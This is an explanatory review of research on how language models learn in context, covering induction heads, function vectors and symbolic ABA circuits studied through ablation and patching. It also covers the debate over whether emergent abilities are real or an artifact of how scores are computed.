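Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's answers that it has found a rule, but not how it found it. To study how, they trace the calculation from the examples in the prompt to the answer, using models whose weights are public. A circuit is a group of parts in the model that together do one job. Most of this work concerns attention heads, because a model needs them to carry information out of the examples.

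### Completing A B C A B

The best-known circuit continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C, because C followed B the last time. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit's steps in 2021 in a small two-layer transformer that had only attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes these steps.

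One head cannot do this alone. A head at the second B could find the first B, since the two tokens match, but it would then copy information from the position of B, and the model needs the token one place later. A previous-token head in the first layer solves this problem by copying information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C now contains the information that B came before. In the second layer, an induction head at the second B produces a query that matches this information. The head then copies what is stored at that position, including the identity of C, which raises C's logit.

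The circuit works for any tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training, so researchers use random tokens to identify induction heads. They give the model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeat it, and measure how much of a head's attention goes from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

Plain induction would fail on the earlier prompt that pairs invented words with "quil" or "zorp". At the last arrow, an induction head would find six earlier arrows, three followed by "quil" and three by "zorp". To choose correctly, it would have to use what came before each arrow.

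Some induction heads can use context in this way. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built long sequences by shuffling short blocks such as "b c a" and "c b a", so that c comes before a in one block and before b in the other. In Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned during the prompt to attend to the token from the matching block, while others in earlier layers did not. The same difference appeared in ordinary English. One prompt described seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then ended with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". One of the adaptive heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a non-adaptive head attended about equally to both.

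The adaptive heads depend on heads in earlier layers. When Saanum and colleagues switched off one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but almost completely lost its ability to pick the right block. The previous-token head must therefore have been passing on information about more than the previous token.

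### Switching heads off and copying activations

An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, but not whether the model uses that information. To test this, researchers use ablation. They switch the head off by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measure how much worse the model does. When Saanum and colleagues switched off every induction head, the two smaller models predicted the block sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads were therefore necessary for this task, at least as a group.

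An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another head may do the same job. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where they warn that the contributions of different heads do not simply add up. For example, a later layer may draw on two heads but work reasonably well with either one. For most heads other than induction heads, ablation even seemed to improve in-context learning. Their score measured how much the model gained from more context, and a model that had become worse at ordinary prediction had more to gain.

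Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model predicts C after A B C A B and D after A B D A B. Researchers can save the induction head's output at the last position of the second run and insert it at the same place in the first. If the prediction moves from C towards D, that output must carry information about which token comes next, since nothing else has changed. The activation is therefore enough to shift the answer when the rest of the network works normally, though the information may also reach the prediction by other routes.

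Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by leaving it intact and replacing all activations outside it with those from a prompt that lacks the relevant pattern. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Function vectors

Copying cannot explain how a model continues "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", because "dirty" does not appear in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector.

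To extract one, they first ran the model on many prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving antonyms, and recorded each head's average output at the last position. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompts no longer showed any consistent rule. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and selected the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they selected 10 of 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

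v(task) = sum over selected heads of the head's average output on prompts for that task

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the activation at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, capitalisation, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No demonstrations (%) | With vector (%) | Shuffled demonstrations (%) | With vector (%) |
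|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These percentages cover only questions that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J means that it answered a little over half of those questions correctly with the vector. Vectors also worked in running text. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "When I think of the word", it gave the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

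The vector cannot contain the answer, since the same vector produces different antonyms for different words. It also had much less effect in late layers, where little of the network remains to act on it. Todd and colleagues concluded that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. Hendel and colleagues independently described similar "task vectors" the same year. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can also insert these while the model is running.

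Function vectors fit well with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which demonstrations mainly identify a task the model already knows. Such a model would need a code that selects one task from many, and a function vector is such a code. GPT-J had presumably learned antonyms and capitals in pretraining, so the experiments explain how a prompt can call up a familiar task better than they explain how a model learns a new one.

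### Which heads drive few-shot accuracy?

Induction heads and function vectors were now rival explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% that contributed most to function vectors. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But the function-vector heads also had fairly high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile in most models, so an experiment on one group could easily pick up the effects of the other.

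Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. They then repeated the ablation but left the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two types of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference between their effects grew with model size.

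The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because researchers choose them for their effect on few-shot answers but choose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to select heads and to test them, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but does not remove this advantage. Function-vector heads were therefore likely to matter, so the finding that the other induction heads hardly did is more informative.

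Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. A model can also do well on Saanum and colleagues' sequences by copying, because the right token always appears earlier in the prompt. Induction heads seem to matter most when the answer is already in the context, and function-vector heads when the context only shows what the task is.

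Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be related. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads might do both jobs, but this fits poorly with their finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores harms performance.

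If induction heads help models develop in-context learning, training a model to copy might improve that ability. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained some models only on ordinary text. For others, they mixed in snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, often at first and then less and less. They used the same amount of computation to train every model of a given size.

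In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network, but few-shot scores stayed about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text was clearly better at Todd and colleagues' tasks. When Sabry and Belz ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer, scores on those tasks fell by 14.6% to 22.6% in the models trained on ordinary text, but by only 4.9% to 14.5% in those trained on the snippets. The models trained on the snippets therefore had noticeably more induction activity but depended on it less.

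The results are strongest for the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters, ordinary text produced earlier and higher peaks of induction activity than the snippets did, so the comparison cannot show whether more induction activity would have helped. The snippets also replaced ordinary text, and models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size. Sabry and Belz found that removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads. They chose the induction heads by induction score alone, and Yin and Steinhardt got the same result until they stopped removing heads that did both jobs, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

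### One concept in several formats

A function vector for antonyms might represent the idea of an opposite or something narrower, such as opposites in a list of English word pairs. Todd and colleagues had shown that their vectors worked in 20 other prompt templates, but these changed only details such as the prefixes and the separators between words. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested larger changes by presenting seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and causes, as English word pairs, as word pairs involving another language, and as multiple-choice questions. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the larger with 70 and 72 billion parameters respectively.

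Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when the prompts had different formats. Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, whatever the format. They summed the outputs of these heads to make what they call concept vectors. The heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but few were the same. In every model, the top 20 heads of each type had at most four in common.

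To compare the vectors' effects, they gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and then asked about "salty". Without a vector, the model gave the first part of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most with each antonym vector.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
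|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The "su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for sweet. The opening bracket matches the start of answers such as "(b)" in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vectors had therefore stored the answer format along with the concept. The concept vectors, by contrast, produced the English antonym each time.

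Concept vectors are weaker in other ways. They could strengthen a task that was already in the prompt, but they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations. Patching also did not identify their heads as important for the answers. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a task that the function-vector heads then carry out, or may be a backup that normally does little. In either case, the most abstract representation they found was not the one that most influenced the answers.

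### An ABA rule in Llama 3

Models have seen antonyms and plurals in their training text, so a rule that applies to arbitrary tokens is a better test of whether they can represent something abstract. Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied two such rules in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In an ABA sequence, the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence, it repeats the second. Given two complete examples made of random tokens, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

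Suppose a model sees the examples "lamp fig lamp" and "rope sun rope", then has to complete "cup tin". The correct answer is "cup". Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head produce this answer.

Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the end of each complete example. At the second "lamp", such a head matches the first "lamp" and copies mainly that token's position within the example rather than the word itself. This gives a label meaning roughly "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example, which is labelled A both times, and so predict that A comes next. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn this prediction back into a word by copying the token that has the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "cup".

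The main evidence comes from patching between pairs of prompts like these:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp fig lamp | rope sun rope | cup tin | cup |
| ABB | fig lamp lamp | sun rope rope | tin cup | cup |

Each complete example ends with the same word in both prompts, and the correct answer is also the same, so these final words differ only in the rule they follow. Yang and colleagues copied a head's output at these words from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the output only represented "lamp" or "rope", the answer would not change. If it represented "same as the second item", the model should apply that to "cup tin" and move towards "tin", which is wrong for both original prompts. A few heads in early layers had this effect. Patching the last position of the prompt in the same way identified the symbolic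 induction heads. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the unfinished example.

The heads' attention patterns fitted the proposal. In ABA prompts, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first, and in ABB prompts from the third to the second. The retrieval heads attended to "cup" under one rule and would attend to "tin" under the other. Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads produced the most similar outputs when tokens had the same role, and the retrieval heads did so when the tokens themselves were the same. Finally, they ablated the heads of each type, starting with the most important, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead ablated the least important heads in the same layers as a control,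 they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

These methods agree, which makes the evidence convincing for this task, although the patching used only 20 prompts per analysis, all of which the model had answered correctly. The ablations show that the model needs these heads for ABA and ABB sequences, but it might need them for many other things too.

Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, since the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those for function-vector heads, so Yang and colleagues regard symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads as essentially the same. This gives function vectors a more general role than selecting a familiar task, because the model could not have stored a rule for "lamp fig lamp" in advance. But Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest that the rule these heads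 carry may depend on the prompt's format.

### Training data that produces symbol abstraction heads

Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences to find out where such heads come from (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). Each prompt had one complete example and one to finish. A 12-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 Small developed symbol abstraction heads much like those in Llama 3.

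Li and Webb used a single number, the flip rate, to compare training conditions. They averaged the network's activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts built from the same tokens, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the activations on a new ABA prompt, or subtracted it on an ABB prompt. The flip rate is how often this made the network switch to the answer the other rule would give. A high rate means the network represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are.

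| Training condition | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 different training examples | near 0 |
| 100,000 different training examples | 100 |
| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0 |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5 |
| 500 tokens, 2 rules | close to 100 |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95 |
| No tokens restricted to one role | 98 |
| All tokens restricted to one role | near 0 |

In the last condition, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and half only as B, so a network could succeed by memorizing each token's role. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts was still nearly perfect, and only the intervention showed that the network was not using a general rule. When Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded. This agrees with the earlier experiments on characters and regression, in which more varied training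 data made networks rely less on memory.

The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed transformer features that seemed useful for handling variables, such as the separation between what an attention head matches and what it copies, but the flip rate stayed at around 90% or higher. It reached 100% even in a plain network without attention, which took about twice as long to train.

A network without attention cannot have symbol abstraction heads, so that last result also means that a high flip rate only shows that a network has some code for the rule that does not depend on the tokens. With two rules, the code only has to distinguish two cases. Even the small transformers did not develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating their internal representation of the two query tokens until the right one was in position to become the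 output. The study is therefore good evidence about how varied data leads to symbol abstraction heads, but it does not explain how the rest of Llama 3's circuit develops. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require a wider range of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies.

### Off-by-one addition

ABA sequences only require a model to repeat an earlier item. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used a rule that adds one to the normal sum. Their prompts contain examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=, and the answer that fits is 7. All six models could do this to some extent, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. Such sums are rare in ordinary text, so the models were probably combining normal addition with an extra step inferred from the prompt.

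Ye and colleagues traced the extra step in Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found a circuit that resembles the one for A B C A B. At the equals sign in "1+1=3", early layers have already computed the answer 2. Heads at the next position attend back to the equals sign and apparently register the difference between this 2 and the 3 in the prompt. At the final equals sign, other heads attend to the earlier answers, pick up the difference and add it to the new sum. These function induction heads, as Ye and colleagues call them, copy an operation instead of the token an ordinary induction head would copy.

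To test this, they replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those heads' outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model answered every problem with the ordinary sum. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference. This is stronger evidence than an ablation that just makes a model fail, because the model could still add normally and lost only the extra step of adding one.

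Different heads do different parts of the computation, and no single head contains the rule. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a simple prompt whose natural continuation was to repeat a digit. One head made the next digit up more likely, another made all higher digits more likely, and others made the original digit or the one below it less likely. Together, nine heads had the effect of adding one.

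The same six heads also helped the model add two instead of one, shift the letters of multiple-choice answers, use a simple cipher and add in base 8. The mechanism is limited in base 8, where the model seems to work out the ordinary sum and then adjust it. This works only if the model knows when to adjust. The table shows how often it changed the right digits, out of 100 prompts of each type, after 32 examples.

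| Adjustment required | Example | Right digits changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93 |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16 = 43, not 41 | 14 |
| Both digits | 13 + 35 = 50, not 48 | 16 |

Gemma usually left the ordinary sum unchanged. It could infer "add one" from examples, but not reliably "add two if the digits carry". Because some sums are the same in both bases, a model that gives the ordinary sum can do better than chance on a counterfactual task without inferring its rule.

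The function induction heads seem to be separate from Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where Ye and colleagues could compare them, the function-vector heads were before layer 20 and the function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31. The function induction heads probably come later because the model has to do the addition before the extra step. The circuit does not account for everything the model does on these problems. All the tasks also involve some kind of shift, so a different operation might use different heads.

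### Symbols in the classical sense

Cognitive scientists such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought requires symbols that combine according to rules. In such a classical system, a rule applies to a variable in the same way whatever its value, just as x + 1 works for any number. The result of one rule can be the input to another, to any depth.

Yang and colleagues' circuit has two features of such a system. It represents a token's role largely apart from the token itself, and it can use the role to look up the token later, much as a computer program uses a variable to find a stored value. This is difficult to explain as retrieval of memorized text, especially since patching can make the model give an answthat is correct for neither prompt. The patching results are stronger evidence than the high score on ABA, because they show an intermediate step that a direct comparison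 of tokens would not need. A critic could object that the score proves little, since any system able to compare tokens could solve such a simple task.

The separation is incomplete, however, because Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of both symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about the specific tokens. They describe the mechanism as an approximate form of symbol processing and suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. Function vectors also change with the format, and Gemma had trouble with a conditional rule, neither of which would be expected of a classical system. None of these experiments tests rules that apply to the results of other rules at any depth. The evidence therefore supports variables that work approximately in short, simple patterns, but not a general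 symbolic system.

The off-by-one circuit is a fairly good example of the compact internal description that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence, because a few heads account for whether the model gives the ordinary sum or the shifted one. It is stronger evidence of emergence than any score on the task could be, though only for one narrow ability.

The largest models in these experiments have about 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models may well use similar mechanisms, since Ye and colleagues found slightly different forms of the off-by-one circuit in four models from three developers. The details are less likely to be the same. Induction heads were about as important as function-vector heads for few-shot accuracy at 70 million parameters but hardly mattered at 7 billion, and another large increase in size could bring further changes.

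Outside researchers cannot patch GPT-6 or Gemini 4, but the methods do extend to some commercial models. Barez and colleagues describe how Gurnee and colleagues read concepts from the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning models are also harder to explain, because a circuit of the kind described here shows how a model chooses one token. GPT-5.4 may write thousands of tokens to solve a puzzle with a scrambled alphabet, storing intermediate results in the text, so even a complete account of its attention heads would explain only single steps.

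## Whether abilities jump or only the scores do

Tracing a circuit can show how a trained model does a task, but not whether the ability appeared suddenly as models grew. The evidence for sudden appearance is mostly test scores plotted against scale, so it depends on how researchers score a model's outputs. A model that gets four of the five digits in a sum right has learned something about addition, but most tests mark its answer wrong.

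### The jumps of 2022

Wei and colleagues took their main examples from five model families. The table lists the smallest model in a family that scored clearly above chance, and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Test | Family | Parameters | Training computation (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 |
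| Mixed arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 50 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 250 |

These thresholds come from models of 2020 to 2022 and are out of date, because developers soon got the same abilities from smaller models. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters later beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU. Even in 2022, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had used less computation than either.

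Those 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. They counted 58 that improved steadily with scale, 25 that jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and 42 that jumped only with PaLM. No model beat chance on another 45, and the last 40 fitted none of these groups. The 45 included Python programming and the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puzzles. AI systems now mostly solve the harder successor to ARC. Analogy tasks were among the most likely to jump and arithmetic tasks were less likely to than expected, but Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern overall.

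Some of these jumps look sharp because there were few models to plot. The Gopher family, for example, had no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. Its score on TruthfulQA could have risen gradually across that fortyfold gap and the graph would look the same.

### Five tokens, one score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the usual metrics can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match counts the answer as correct only if all five tokens are right, which has probability p⁵. A different score, the average number of wrong tokens, is 5(1 − p).

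| Probability that a token is right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The first two steps in the table raise p by the same amount, and each reduces the number of wrong tokens by 1.5. But the first raises exact match by 3 percentage points and the second by 30.

To connect this with scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token follows a simple scaling law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss is −log p, an answer of L tokens is fully right with probability

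accuracy = p^L = exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

Every quantity in this formula changes smoothly, but on a graph with a logarithmic axis for model size, accuracy on long answers stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect for a different reason. A model gets the point if it gives the right option the highest probability, so with two options, an increase in that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score on the question from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps.

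Small test sets can make a score curve look even more abrupt. A model with p = 0.2 gets about one answer in 3,000 fully right, so on a test of 200 questions it would almost certainly score zero and appear to have no ability. Testing too few large models can also make a curve look abrupt, as with Gopher.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads one of the numbers in a sum may get several digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the assumption is false and use the formula only to show the general shape of the curve.

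### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and artificial jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

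This is good evidence that small models had some ability that exact-match scoring did not detect. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout, because there were only four models and none had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues' scores for three-digit addition, with 50 demonstrations, cover more model sizes and allow a rough check. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the probability of getting one digit right would be the cube root of the exact-match score.

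| GPT-3 parameters | Exact match (%) | Implied accuracy per digit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 11.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 17.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 20.8 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 43.8 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 93.0 |

Accuracy per digit rises by 9 points while the model grows more than fiftyfold, then by 23 points when its size doubles. Many of the sums have four digits, and a GPT-3 token can contain more than one digit, but treating every answer as four digits long gives much the same pattern. So exact-match scoring exaggerated the jump in GPT-3's addition, but probably did not create all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a proposal by Caballero and colleagues that a scaling law can have a real break, where its slope changes, and say that this explanation and their own could both be true.

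In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-bench as a whole. If the abilities themselves jumped, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. More than 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

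The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how common the two metrics are. If most BIG-bench tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues make a stronger point about the number of comparisons. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families give some 88,000 combinations (they say about a million), and a few will look like jumps by chance.

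For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that labelled handwritten characters also showed a jump when they got credit only for labelling a whole series correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump, but they don't show how often that happened with language models.

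Schaeffer made a broader claim in public than the published paper does. He told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". A figure caption in the preprint likewise said that the metrics create emergent abilities. The wording in the published version fits the evidence better. The same caption there says only that the choice of metric can explain emergent abilities, and the paper adds that language models may still have them.

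### When almost right is still wrong

Partial credit is often the wrong measure for a user. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. The ReFORM Reading Group at Stanford made this point in 2026 slides, also titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, and doubted that many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability. If a model goes from getting 3% of answers fully right to 77%, its usefulness has changed quickly, even if nothing inside it changed quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want.

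The same applies to dangerous abilities. Someone worried about models writing malicious code needs to know when models will be able to write code that works, and a steady decline in the number of wrong tokens is useful only if it helps predict that.

The metric argument suggests that one could make such a prediction by measuring p in small models, extending its curve to a larger model and calculating p^L. But Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their explanation to models that already existed, and finding a smooth curve once the results are known is much easier than choosing the right curve beforehand. Wei and colleagues had already seen that, on six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved before its test scores did, but they said this did not tell them at what scale the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the metric argument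 had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

In their original paper, Wei and colleagues gave two replies to the metric explanation. The first was that jumps also appeared under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. This reply turned out to be weak, because Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations showed that both metrics can also react sharply to small changes in the error rate. The second was that many jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. That rules out p^L as the explanation, but the score can still jump when the right option becomes more probable than the others. Checking whether a multiple-choice jump is real therefore requires looking at the probabilities the model gives each option.

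### Learning the format before the answer

Even a continuous score can mislead, because a model can become more likely to give the right answer without getting better at distinguishing it from the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 5% and the remaining 80% to other words. A larger model has learned that the answer must be one of the four letters and gives each of them 25%. The probability of the right answer has risen fivefold, even though the larger model still rates all four letters equally likely. A third model that gives the right letter 70% has learned something about the question itself.

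Wei and colleagues found a pattern like this in three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, its log-probabilities for right and wrong options at first moved together. Only at a certain scale did they separate, and accuracy then rose substantially. The early improvement in loss on those tasks is therefore poor evidence that small models were getting better at choosing an answer.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, removed the effect by rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options always summed to 100%. They scored 56 models by the squared distance between the rescaled probability of the right option and 1. The jump disappeared on a BIG-bench test of questions in Persian, one of the tasks Wei and colleagues had used to illustrate emergence, but it remained on MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic. The metric argument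 therefore seems to explain the jump on the Persian questions but is not sufficient to explain the jumps on the other two tests.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe the text that small models produce, not how well they perform a task, so the jumps support the possibility of sudden reorganisation more than they support any claim about abilities.

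### A threshold in pretraining loss

Model size is a poor variable to plot abilities against, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pretraining loss instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. They also did 28 smaller training runs from scratch.

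Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the beginning as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models lack it at higher pretraining loss and have it at lower loss.

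A threshold in loss can explain why abilities seem to require a certain size. With a fixed amount of training text, the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted reduces to

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants, with α positive here. If an ability needs a loss below η, the model needs more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More text lowers L∞, and with it the required size. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, for example, a model reaches a loss of 2.2 at about 2.5 billion parameters if it trains on 300 billion tokens, but at about 1.1 billion if it trains on 1.4 trillion. (Their text was different from Du's, so these sizes only illustrate the effect.)

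Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from the metric by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The probability also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score started improving earlier, but they showed that it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. In their version, lower is better. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 1.5 on average if it puts all its probability on A, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, and the models scored below 0.75 only after the threshold.

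Du and colleagues used the same reasoning against the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA. They calculated the score that guessing would get on the four tasks and found that only the largest model did better. Their calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the score by the number of options, which Du's team inferred from how low the scores were. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sensibly concludes that a continuous metric is not enough, and that researchers also have to compare the score with what a model could get without mastering the task.

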